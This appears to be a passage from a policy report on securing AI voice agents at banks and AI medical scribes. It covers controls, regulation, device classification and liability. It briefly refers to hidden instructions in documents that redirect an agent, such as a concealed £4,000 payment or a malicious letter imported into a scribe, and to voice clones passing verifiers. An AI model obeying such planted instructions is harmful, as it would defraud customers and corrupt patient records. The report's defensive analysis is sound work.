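Investigators need some call recordings. EU customers normally have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so a bank that deletes every recording after a month may be unable to find out what happened. A bank could instead delete recordings of balance enquiries quickly and keep recordings of calls that led to payments or changes of contact details, with restricted access.

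A useful log records everything the model received, including imported documents and old notes. It also records each tool call, whether the software allowed it, and the name of anyone who approved it. The voice agent's account should be able to add entries but not alter them.

### What each control leaves and costs

| Control | Stops | Leaves | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check outside the model | Requests beyond what the verified caller may do | A thief who has passed the identity check | Refuses some honest but unusual requests, such as a carer's | Tests on simulated companies |
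| Second-channel confirmation | Clones, and hidden instructions that change a payment | Customers deceived into confirming; stolen phones | Delay; excludes people without the right device | Card payments |
| Spending and rate limits | Large losses, mass attacks and guessing | Thefts below the limit | Holds up large honest payments; attackers can lock customers out | Reasoning |
| Human approval | Errors that a reviewer notices | Plausible errors | Staff time; waits outside office hours | Experiments on review of drafts |
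| Isolated services | Spread from one flawed program to others | False text in the note itself | More systems to run and update | Reasoning |
| Short retention | Theft of old recordings | Theft of recent ones | Loss of evidence | Reasoning |
| Detailed logs | Repeat attacks, once someone investigates | The first attack | Another store of private data to protect | Reasoning |

The card figure is for strong customer authentication, the European requirement for two independent proofs of identity. *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (The Paypers, 2026), an account of a webinar by consultants, reports that card payments that used it had about half the fraud rate of those that didn't. The two groups of payments may have differed in other ways, and none were made through a voice agent. Fraudsters have also moved to deceiving customers into paying them, which accounts for about 70% of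 fraud in credit transfers and would continue even if checks on the payer's identity were perfect.

Staff time depends on how many calls the bank sends for approval. At a bank with 130,000 calls a month, approving 2% of them at three minutes each would take staff 130 hours a month. Sending every payment to staff would defeat the purpose of the voice agent.

The loss of access is harder to quantify. Customers who phone because they are blind, have no smartphone or live where mobile coverage is poor can't confirm in an app. NIST tells organisations that send codes by phone to offer alternatives, and it accepts a printed card of single-use codes. Customers can use such a card with any phone, but a fraudster can persuade them to read a code aloud.

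### What the rules require

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, states that "biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." It allows other biometrics only together with a physical device, and requires that users have a non-biometric alternative. The standard covers people who interact with government information systems and doesn't bind private banks.

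NIST requires biometric systems to admit no more than one impostor in 10,000, but the test for this uses impostors who don't try to sound or look like the customer. Hong and colleagues set their verifier to this rate, and many voice clones still passed.

In joint guidance from 2021, US bank supervisors told banks that a single form of authentication is inadequate for high-risk transactions and that call centres also need proper controls. The guidance doesn't ban voice authentication, but it makes a voiceprint alone hard to defend for a large transfer.

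EU rules regulate payments more closely than voice authentication. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets technical standards for strong customer authentication, which requires two of three things: something the customer knows, something she has and something she is. For remote electronic payments, the authentication code must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, so changing either invalidates it. This would block the hidden £4,000 request. In 2019 the European Banking Authority listed voice recognition as an acceptable example of "something she is", which conflicts with NIST's position.

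Those standards may leave a gap for voice agents. The 2015 EU directive behind them treats telephone orders as not needing the same level of protection as electronic payments. It is debatable whether a call answered entirely by software is still a telephone order.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, covers the systems around the agent. Firms must manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and keep a register of technology suppliers. In July 2026 the European Central Bank told euro-area banks to have a plan for AI-enabled cyber threats by 31 October, according to Yubico's *What the European Central Bank's October 2026 AI cyber mandate means* (2026). Yubico sells security keys, so it benefits if banks tighten their checks, but its advice that help desks include a step a generated voice can't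 complete is sound.

US hospitals are still covered by the existing HIPAA Security Rule, as the government has moved the final version of its update from May 2026 to July 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). The proposal would mandate multi-factor authentication, expand encryption and require more vulnerability testing, but the existing duties remain fully enforceable (Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*). More than 100 health systems and other provider organisations asked the government to withdraw the proposal, citing its cost and timetable (Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*). Multi-factor authentication would protect staff accounts, but it would not stop a malicious instruction in a letter that a properly logged-in physician imports.

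### When a scribe counts as a medical device

Regulators classify scribes by their intended purpose, so adding a feature or an advertising claim can change a scribe's status. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026) sets out the UK's position, and Australia's regulator, the TGA, uses nearly identical examples. The US column is partly inferred from the FDA's general criteria for decision-support software.

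| What the scribe does | UK and Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| Summarises it, or drafts a medication list, for review | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| Suggests diagnoses or treatments for review | Device, though Australia exempts some from registration | Often not a device, if the clinician can check the basis and the decision isn't urgent |
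| Orders tests without review | Device | Probably a device |

On the first row, the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a US think tank, also concludes that a tool that only transcribes notes would likely fall outside FDA oversight. In the EU, an outside body must generally certify software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions. A scribe that only transcribes probably isn't a medical device there either, but it is less clear whether one that summarises is. EU device law also applies in Northern Ireland, so a vendor may face different rules in Belfast and London.

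Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on its marketing as much as its software. In an MHRA example, an ordinary summarising scribe becomes a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer elsewhere doesn't cancel such a claim.

Britain has loosened its position. In 2025 NHS England told hospitals that a scribe using generative AI to summarise was likely to be a medical device, but it has since revised its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* to match the MHRA's view. Vendors had been slow to register under the earlier guidance. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of products on sale in November 2025, found 118 scribes, of which only nine explicitly claimed to be devices in the lowest risk class.

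Australia is getting stricter about enforcement. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) found AI scribes that had begun to influence clinicians' decisions, and announced in August that it would act against suppliers of unapproved devices, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026).

Under these classifications, a scribe can draft a patient's medication list without counting as a medical device, largely because a clinician confirms the result. The exemption therefore relies on the same human review that performed poorly in experiments. England has a national registry of scribe suppliers to guide buyers, but suppliers certify themselves, as Bird & Bird notes in *Ambient scribing in the NHS*.

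### Who is responsible when a safeguard fails

The model's developer can make it harder to fool but doesn't know a customer's payment limit or which records a physician may open. The company that sells the voice agent or scribe decides how to connect the model to other programs, how well to isolate those programs and how long to keep recordings. The bank or clinic controls the payment or record system, which is the final point where a bad request can be refused.

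Real failures can involve safeguards that different parties control. Clinics and hospitals could not have repaired the PDF service that HiddenLayer described, but they could have given the scribe's account less access to their records. Pipecat's developers had to fix their testing program, but each operator chose whether to expose it to the internet.

Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations even when a supplier runs the technology. HIPAA places security obligations on both a hospital and the vendors that handle patient data for it.

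The sharpest dispute in health care is over how much responsibility clinicians should bear. The TGA holds health professionals responsible for obtaining consent and for the accuracy of what enters the record. The MHRA wants manufacturers to design out hazards first and ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk. By that ranking, a vendor that relies on telling clinicians to "always check the note" has chosen the weakest option. However, the MHRA's guidance doesn't cover scribes that aren't medical devices, and most ordinary scribes aren't.

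Heidi's head of security argued that jailbreaks are a known property of language models. If so, that is a reason for the scribe's vendor to build controls around the model, which a hospital can't do for software it only rents.

In payments, the dispute is about who bears the loss. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) concerned a customer who lost about €700 after typing her login details into a fake copy of her Polish bank's website. The bank refused a refund, alleging gross negligence. In October the court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and can then try to recover the money by proving gross negligence. It may withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and tells the authorities why. The same rule would presumably apply if a clone of a customer's voice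 persuaded a bank's agent to pay, since the customer would not have authorised the payment.

A customer whom a fraudster tricks into making the payment herself has much weaker protection. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would give her a full refund if the fraudster impersonated her bank and she promptly reported the fraud to the bank and the police. This would cover a call that used a bank employee's cloned voice, but not one that used her son's. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that the bank would have to prove any fraud or gross negligence on her part.

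The European Parliament has tentatively scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and the refund rules would probably start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). The regulation would also let banks delay refunds of unauthorised payments when they have justified grounds to suspect gross negligence, which would weaken the protection that the court has just confirmed. It would require phone companies to fight forged caller numbers, but it wouldn't let banks claim compensation from those companies.

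### Should banks stop using voice?

In May 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, urged regulators to ban banks from relying solely on voice authentication (*To Do*, 2024). Later evidence on voice clones supports that ban, and a customer can't change her voice after someone copies it.

Voice is useful as one signal among several because it hinders thieves who have bought a customer's personal details but have no recording of her. It is also easy for customers who can't remember a PIN or use an app.

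How much a voice check adds depends on the attacker. Suppose a verifier accepts 97% of customers, 3% of strangers and 70% of voice clones. A customer is then about 32 times as likely to match as a stranger (97/3), but only about 1.4 times as likely as a clone (97/70). A mismatch is stronger evidence about clones than a match is, because clones fail ten times as often as customers do (30% against 3%).

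A bank can reasonably add checks when a caller's voice doesn't match, but it shouldn't remove any when the voice does match. It also shouldn't block callers for a mismatch alone, because voice clones are rare and most of the people it turned away would be genuine customers.

NIST's total ban is stricter than this reasoning requires, but it is easier to enforce. A bank that keeps voice as a minor check will face constant pressure to shorten calls by skipping the other checks when the voice matches.
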